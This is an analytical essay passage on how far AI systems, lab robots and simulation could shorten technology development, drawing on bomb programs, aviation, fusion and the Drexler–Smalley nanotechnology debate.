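An AI system may not need a beginner to do the lab work, because it can sometimes control the equipment itself. Chan and colleagues describe a two-armed robot, directed by AI models, that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. In three other experiments, a liquid-handling robot assembled DNA with the expected sequence by following instructions that an OpenAI model had written.

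A larger system appeared in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes AutoDNA, a system built by a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its AI agents search the literature, choose materials, plan an experiment, write the code to run it and revise the plan based on the results. In one demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital data in DNA and read it back correctly, using 11,382 machine operations. In most earlier laboratories of this kind, experts had to set up the instruments and fix the procedure beforehand.

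Robots also change which skills a laboratory needs. A robot repeats a movement the same way each time, so its builders supply the manual skill once, much as manufacturers did with PCR machines, though somebody still has to repair it. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an AI system proposed 1,933 hypotheses about yeast and robots tested some of them, but people still did some of the physical work and decided what the system could investigate, according to The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*. James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds virtual laboratories, told Scientific American that only limited kinds of experiments can be automated so far, mostly in chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

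Experienced scientists also have judgment about what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to the point where the scientists had to choose their next step, then compared each agent's choice with the laboratory's. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment without a hint. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge they needed. Much of what people mean by experience is recognizing when such knowledge matters. However, the scoring treats the laboratory's decision as the right one, and some of the agents' other choices may have been reasonable. The test also comes from a company's own preprint.

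### What one copy learns

An AI system may be slow to gain experience, but it can pass that experience on much more easily than a person can. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel makes this case in his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines a company copying its best engineers a million times as AI workers, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". He is 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

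People can't copy a designer's skill, so weapons laboratories have to train each new designer from the start. If an AI system could reach a top designer's level once, each further copy would need only the computing power to run it. Teams of AI systems could be copied the same way. Copies of a system that had built a laser could start work anywhere that had the parts, without the personal contact that the laboratories in Collins's study needed.

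Copying works best for the kind of tacit knowledge that experts have but never wrote down. An AI system might even collect some of it from records of their work. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model put expert tutors' unwritten know-how into guidelines, which novice tutors then used to answer students. But tutoring happens in words, so the records contain most of what matters. Records of a weapons designer's or a machinist's work would usually leave out much more.

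Bodily skill copies well only between identical robots. A system that has learned a task with one robot arm may have to relearn part of it with a different arm, and it can't load the skill into a person it has hired. Community knowledge, such as the weapons designers' sense of how close a test should come to its prediction, is probably somewhere in between. Copies of one system could share such standards from the first day, but only if the system had already learned them from real tests, as the designers did over many years.

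The first copy still has to learn the skill. Earlier studies disagreed about whether language models choose better experiments when they see the results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) compared models that saw the results with models that didn't, and found that models from several families learned from the results. But what a model learns during a task doesn't normally change its weights. To pass the lesson on, the developer has to either save the model's notes, which brings back the problem of incomplete documents, or train the model again on the record of the work.

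Suppose, as an invented example, that a skill takes 1,000 attempts to learn and each bench allows one attempt a day. Ten people learning alone at ten benches would each need 1,000 days. In practice people learn faster than this because they talk to each other, but they can't pass on everything that way. Ten copies of an AI system at ten robot benches could pool their results and finish in 100 days, if the attempts can run side by side. Adding 1,000 more copies wouldn't help without more benches. If each attempt depends on the result of the one before, even the ten copies would need 1,000 days.

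Copying workers could also make secrets more valuable. Patel notes that General Motors could hire as many Tesla engineers as it liked, or one day clone equivalent ones, and would still lack Tesla's self-driving software and the millions of hours of driving behind it. If every developer can copy excellent workers, a developer's lead depends more on its private data.

### A machine to take apart

A captured machine would help an AI system only if people or robots could take it apart and measure it. The system could probably shorten the calculations that follow, such as those Tupolev's engineers made to adapt the design to Soviet sheet metal. Developers might one day use the Shenzhen laboratory's films of its graduates at work to train an AI system or a robot to take machines apart, though nobody has reported doing so. Followers would still need factories to make the parts.

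### Materials, plants and time

Even with all the shortcuts, a developer still has to obtain materials, build plants and wait for tests to finish. It is unclear how much an AI system could speed up these steps by other means.

An AI system could plausibly speed up the physical work a lot. Better designs can reduce the size of the plants a project needs, as the simple centrifuge did for enriching uranium. Better planning could also prevent some of the delays that put programs like Kurchatov's behind their targets. An AI system with money could hire people and advise thousands of them at once, whereas the Soviet Union had only a few hundred specialists to send to China. Robots could work through the night. Factories can also go up much faster than experts expect, as the first large Soviet reactor did.

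The evidence so far mostly supports the other side. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44 percent said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. That would make the backlog more common in the sample, but the reported backlogs would still be real. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 89 percent spent more than a tenth of the time saved checking its answers.

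The hydrogen bomb gives a rough idea of how much time a perfect theorist could save. If each country had found the two-stage idea on the day its government ordered a bomb, and had then taken as long to build and test it as it really did, the Soviet Union would have saved two months, China nine, the United States eleven, Britain about thirteen and France fourteen. All five already had plants and a team that had built a fission bomb. A perfect theorist might have saved less time on the first fission bombs, because building plants and producing material took most of the time.

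Robots and hired workers could shorten the remaining stages, but someone has to build the robots and their factories, and more labor may not shorten every wait, such as the months it takes to make ASML's mirrors. An AI system would probably save the most time where a simulation can replace a physical test. Where a reactor has to run for months to make its plutonium, or an engine has to survive thousands of hours on a test stand, more intelligence could reduce the number of runs but could hardly shorten each one.

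The table compares what each shortcut saved past followers with how easily an AI system could get it.

| Shortcut | What it saved past followers | Could an AI system have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the technology works | No measurable years, but it persuaded governments to start or spend more | Yes, for anything that exists, and so could its rivals |
| Published documents | Helped small teams design simple centrifuges in about two years | Yes, though models have given wrong advice despite having them |
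| Stolen documents | Probably one to two years for the Soviet bomb, but Pakistan may have lost time | Only by theft or from somebody who leaks them |
| A finished machine | Two months before the Soviet B-29 copy first flew, compared with the original, and probably much more compared with a Soviet design of similar quality | Only if somebody gets one and takes it apart |
| Experienced people | Probably years on China's enrichment plant, less where advisers lacked the relevant experience | Partly, since copies can share judgment, but hand skill needs trained people or suitable robots |
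| Materials, plants and testing time | Nothing, because each follower had to supply its own | No, though better designs, hired workers and robots could shorten the work |

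## Can nature and physical theory replace a leader's proof for a superintelligent first mover?

A first mover, a developer building something that no one has built before, has no plans to steal, veterans to hire or working machine to take apart, however intelligent it is. It also lacks a leader's proof that its goal is reachable. Writers who expect a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any person) to quickly invent new technologies reply that it could find such proof elsewhere. Cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves, and brains show that general intelligence can run on about 20 watts. Known physics also lets an engineer calculate whether a machine would work before anyone builds it.

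The usual example is a tiny machine that would make things, including copies of itself, by putting molecules in place one at a time. It could do without the large plants that took most of the first bomb project's money. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes becomes a trillion bacteria, weighing about a gram, in a little over 13 hours, and with unlimited food would become a million tons in 27 hours. A machine that copied itself as quickly and built with metal or diamond could grow its own factory.

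### The argument from cells

The physicist Richard Feynman made an early version of the argument in a talk in December 1959, published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960). He calculated that if each bit of information took 100 atoms, all the world's books would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. He had no practical way to do this, but he argued that the known laws of physics allowed it, unlike anti-gravity, which would be possible only if physicists were wrong about those laws. He also knew that cells did something similar, storing each bit in about 50 atoms of DNA. He concluded that physics did not forbid arranging atoms one by one, and that people had not done it "because we are too big."

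Feynman was less sure how to get there. He suggested building mechanical hands at a quarter of the normal size, using them to build hands a quarter the size of those, and so on. Six rounds would produce a lathe about four thousand times smaller than usual. The builders would have to make their tools more precise in every round, which he called "a very long and very difficult program."

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler made a fuller case for "assemblers", programmable machines that would bond atoms together in almost any stable pattern. His main evidence was the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells by following instructions copied from DNA. He also used cells to answer several objections. For example, heat makes molecules vibrate, but the machinery that copies DNA in some cells still makes fewer than one error in 100 billion operations.

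Drexler acknowledged that assemblers would differ from anything in a cell, and that no cell makes diamond fiber. He argued that evolution works through small changes, so life could never shut down its protein machinery and replace it with something better. He noted that cars outrun cheetahs, though evolution never produced a car. This explains why the absence of assemblers in nature doesn't count against them, but it gives no reason to think they would work.

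Drexler relied on calculation in *Nanosystems* (1992). Seven of its sixteen chapters cover the physics, six cover machine parts and factories, and only two cover how to develop the technology. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) summarizes the main design as a factory that takes in small organic molecules and makes a one-kilogram object in about an hour. Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. The engineer asks whether some design would work, not which design is best, and can therefore leave wide margins for small errors in the calculations.

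Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, thinks that a superintelligence could take this kind of reasoning much further than people can. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, very intelligent humans discover that slower beings in another universe are simulating them. The humans deduce that universe's physics from a few images and get the beings to mix chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. The story illustrates his view but isn't evidence for it, because Yudkowsky chose how much the images would reveal. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* treats designs like Drexler's as a minimum for what a superintelligence could build, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) he and Nate Soares argue that it might also find methods that people can't foresee.

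### Drexler, Smalley and Jones

Baum's *Nanotechnology* (2003) introduces an exchange of letters between Drexler and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley, printed in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler answered that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, needed no such fingers, because they would move whole reactive molecules into position.

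Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry but said they need water. Biology can't make steel, copper, aluminum or crystalline silicon, so an assembler that depended on enzymes couldn't either. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together without a solvent, and this control would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley still thought that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that the list of reliable reactions was "very, very short."

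Drexler used enzymes to show that precise assembly needs no fingers, but the machine he proposed lacked most of what makes enzymes work. Cells prove that molecular machines can build proteins in water, but not that other machines can build diamond without water. The case for those machines therefore rests on Drexler's calculations.

Smalley overstated his case too. Chemists had shown in the 1980s that many enzymes also work in organic solvents with very little water. A factory that made only a few materials might need only a short list of reliable reactions. The New Atlantis (2004) judged that no critic had sustained a scientific case against Drexler, though a design that nobody has refuted may still fail when somebody builds it.

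The physicist Richard Jones accepts that cells are Drexler's best argument, but he points out that they work differently from the rigid machines Drexler proposes. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, he explains that a very small machine in water faces conditions that barely affect large machines. The water acts as if it were thick, its molecules constantly jostle the machine, and surfaces stick together. Cells use the jostling to bring their parts together and the stickiness to hold them there, while a rigid machine with gears has to overcome both. Jones doesn't think that Drexler's approach breaks any physical law, but he calls it "the least likely to deliver results."

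Others have stated the objection more strongly than Jones did. According to Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology*, a magazine introduced his 2008 article on tiny medical robots by claiming that such robots violate the laws of physics. The abstract of Jones (2008), *Rupturing the nanotech rapture*, predicts only that such machines will be "more bio than bot."

Jones's objection is strongest against the tiny submarines that illustrators draw in human blood. He says the conditions he describes apply in water at ordinary temperatures, while Drexler's factories would be sealed and dry inside. Even there, heat would shake the parts, and surfaces could stick. A commenter on *The hard limits of hard nanotech* replies that laboratory microscopes have positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. So heat alone doesn't rule out precise control,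 but these microscopes are large and move atoms one at a time, and nobody has shown that billions of tiny devices could work together. According to Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, Jones challenged Drexler's supporters in 2005 to repeat their simulations with realistic heat and jostling.

Jones would also be surprised if engineers could make an artificial life form better adapted to the Earth than life itself. He may be right, but a superintelligent AI would need only a machine that did a particular job in conditions its builders controlled. A jet, for example, flies faster than a falcon even though it can't find its own fuel or reproduce.

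A first mover could build with proteins, as cells do, and have good proof that the method works but a limited range of products. Or it could try to build with diamond and metal, which would be much more useful, but there is no natural proof that this would work. Drexler planned to begin with protein machines and use them to build tougher ones, so the proof from nature would cover only the first part of his plan.

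Drexler wrote in 1986 that assemblers would arrive within ten to fifty years, or by 2036 at the latest. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected them to be helping overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s. Drexler later wrote, in a new edition of *Engines of Creation*, that a misreading of the book had made the subject taboo in the United States for a decade. The taboo may explain some of the delay, although it did not constrain laboratories elsewhere.

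Drexler's argument did lead some people to start work. Even Smalley, who thought the central machine in *Engines of Creation* was impossible, told Drexler that reading the book in 1991 had set off his own work in nanotechnology. Feynman's influence is less clear. Toumey (2008) asks in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* whether Feynman's talk led scientists to do anything they would not have done anyway.

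### Birds, the Sun and the brain

Throughout human history, people could see from birds that flight was possible, but the Wright brothers didn't make the first powered airplane flight until December 1903. *Studies on flight*, from IMSS, a museum of the history of science in Florence, describes Leonardo da Vinci's designs for machines with wings that the pilot would flap using his arms and legs. Leonardo later realized that human muscles were too weak to power them.

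A bird's wing provides both lift and propulsion, and National Wildlife Federation's *The Mystery of Flight* reports that flapping has long confounded researchers. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley separated the two functions, with a fixed wing for lift and something else for propulsion, an arrangement airplanes still use. The helicopter is the closest people have come to the flight of birds, according to University of Houston's *Wings*, and it arrived 36 years after the airplane.

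Watching birds did help the Wrights, who had already decided that balance was the main problem. Science News' *From the June 28, 1930, issue* (1930) attributes their success at keeping their balance to having seen how birds use their wing tips. Orville Wright later compared learning about flight from birds to learning a trick from a magician, since the observer notices the important movements only after he knows what to look for.

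Birds also left doubt about whether a machine big enough to carry a person could fly. Shortly before the Wrights flew, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that as a flying machine gets larger, its weight grows faster than its wing area. His geometry was right, but he underestimated what engineers could do with a light engine. An existence proof from nature strictly covers only the size and materials that nature used, so proteins leave similar doubt about whether we can build with diamond.

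The Sun proves that fusion can release energy for billions of years. By 1939 Hans Bethe had worked out the reactions in which stars turn hydrogen into helium, and in 1952 the hydrogen bomb released fusion energy on a large scale. On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory at Livermore, was the first laboratory to get more energy out of fusion than its lasers had delivered to the target. The fusion released 3.15 megajoules, far less than the bomb had, and the lasers delivered 2.05. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules of electricity for that shot, so the facility was still far from being a power station.

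Engineers can't copy the way the Sun produces power. Its core generates less than 300 watts per cubic meter, about as much as a compost heap, and the Sun is bright only because it is enormous. Supplying a power station with three gigawatts of heat would take a cube of the Sun's core more than 200 meters on a side, at a pressure of more than 200 billion atmospheres. Laboratories therefore use rarer forms of hydrogen that fuse much more easily, and confine them with lasers or magnets instead of gravity.

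The brain has also been a poor guide to how to build artificial intelligence. When John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed the 1956 summer workshop that gave the field its name, they thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer. Today's language models use networks loosely inspired by nerve cells, but developers train them differently from how children learn, on chips that each use hundreds of watts. A superintelligent AI would not need proof that machines can be intelligent. The brain would still be proof that the same work can take far less power, but the AI would have to find out how brains manage this or find another way.

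### Calculating before building

Physicists and engineers have sometimes known that a technology was possible without having an example in nature. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realized that if some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a nuclear chain reaction would follow. He suspected beryllium and later indium, but neither worked. He learned that the right element was uranium only after Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found fission in December 1938. Enrico Fermi had a reactor running four years later.

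Drexler's favorite comparison is spaceflight. According to Fourmilab's review of one of his later books, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had shown by 1903 that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit, though he had no idea how to build the engines or the guidance. The rocket that launched Sputnik burned kerosene instead of hydrogen. In Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler says that rocket physics was well understood early in the twentieth century, but engineers could not yet build large aerospace vehicles.

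| Goal | What showed it was possible | First success | Years between | How the builders' route differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Birds | 1903 | All of history | Fixed wings and propellers |
| Fusion energy in a laboratory | The Sun, explained by 1939 | 2022 | 83 | Different fuel, heated by lasers |
| Orbit | Tsiolkovsky's calculations, 1903 | 1957 | 54 | Kerosene instead of hydrogen |
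| Nuclear chain reaction | Szilard's idea, 1933 | 1942 | 9 | Uranium instead of beryllium or indium |

Like the table of bomb programs, this one includes only successes. The waits also varied enormously, and nobody could have worked them out from the proof. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a book chapter that Drexler co-wrote, argues that engineers can calculate how a molecular machine will behave, but that timetables "can't be calculated from the laws of nature." *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* likewise gives no firm estimate of how long it would take to get from one tiny device to a full-size factory, because part of the time would go on debugging and redesign.

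Feynman's talk contains a small test of such forecasts. He offered $1,000 for the first motor that would fit in a cube 1/64 of an inch wide and another $1,000 for the first book page shrunk to 1/25,000 of its normal size, and he didn't expect to wait long for either. An engineer won the motor prize within a year using ordinary tools, but no one claimed the other until 1985.

A lack of theory can also delay a technology. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* argues that engineers knew the principle of the electrical relay in the 1820s but didn't build computers from relays until much later because nobody understood computation well enough. An AI that was very good at theory might notice many cases where people already have the parts and lack only the idea. The two-stage hydrogen bomb was partly such a case.

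The bomb programs also show how badly a good calculation can fail. During the war, physicists at Los Alamos worried that an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, but they correctly calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. On 1 March 1954, the same laboratory's Castle Bravo thermonuclear test released fifteen megatons instead of the expected six or so, because its designers had wrongly assumed that part of the fuel would contribute very little. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

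In the atmosphere calculation, the physicists had only to show that one quantity stayed below another, and they could make assumptions that favored ignition. The designers of Castle Bravo needed an exact figure, and one mistaken input made theirs wrong. Exploratory engineering tries to ask only whether a quantity stays within a limit, as the atmosphere calculation did. But Drexler's factory depends on a long series of such answers, and a wide margin on each can't protect it from a reaction that nobody thought to include.

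### How much would better simulation change?

A leader's success can prompt others to start, and its experience can help them drop failing routes and skip steps. Natural examples and calculations are fairly good substitutes for that success. Cells don't record the designs that evolution tried and abandoned, but calculation can rule out routes, as it eventually ruled out Teller's early hydrogen bomb design. A superintelligent theorist would probably have reached that result years sooner.

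Skipping steps is harder, because a first mover has to replace real tests with simulated ones. Aircraft designers have already replaced some of theirs. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, and about eleven for the 787, which first flew in 2009. Computers had made most of the tests unnecessary, but airflow over a wing was also well studied, and engineers had decades of measurements to check the programs against. The 787 still reached its first customer more than three years late, largely because of trouble with suppliers and assembly.

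Fusion is a less encouraging example. The National Ignition Facility's designers had some of the world's best computers and data from decades of nuclear tests, and their simulations suggested that it would achieve ignition by 2012. The campaign ended that year well short of its goal. Before the successful shot ten years later, a model that combined simulations with the results of earlier shots gave better-than-even odds of success. The forecast improved because the scientists had measured the results of many failed shots.

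The simulations of Castle Bravo would have been wrong on any computer, because the error was in the physics that people put into them. A more capable AI might have questioned the assumption about the fuel, and a fairly small laboratory experiment could have tested it. Superior intelligence would probably help a first mover most by identifying the few measurements that matter before it spends years on a large machine, though it would still have to make those measurements.

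A long project also needs each prediction to be very reliable. Suppose that a new machine depends on 100 untried steps, and that a simulation is right about each of them 99 times in 100. If its errors are independent, the chance that it is right about all of them is only about 37 percent. A developer that can test each step as it goes can find most of the errors with little work, whereas one that builds the whole machine first learns only that something is wrong. Raising the simulation's reliability to 99.9 percent per step raises that chance to about 90 percent, so better simulation would help a lot, provided that it is equally good at steps unlike any it has been checked against.

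Protein design is the best example of combining data from nature with computation. In 1986 Drexler wrote that the best programs could not predict how a long protein chain would fold. By 2020 AlphaFold 2 could do it for most proteins, and scientists can now design proteins that don't exist in nature. But DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century, nearly all from proteins that had evolved. Nobody has a comparable collection for machines made of diamond. An AI designing them would have to calculate their behavior from basic physics, which is slow for large structures, or make and measure a great many.
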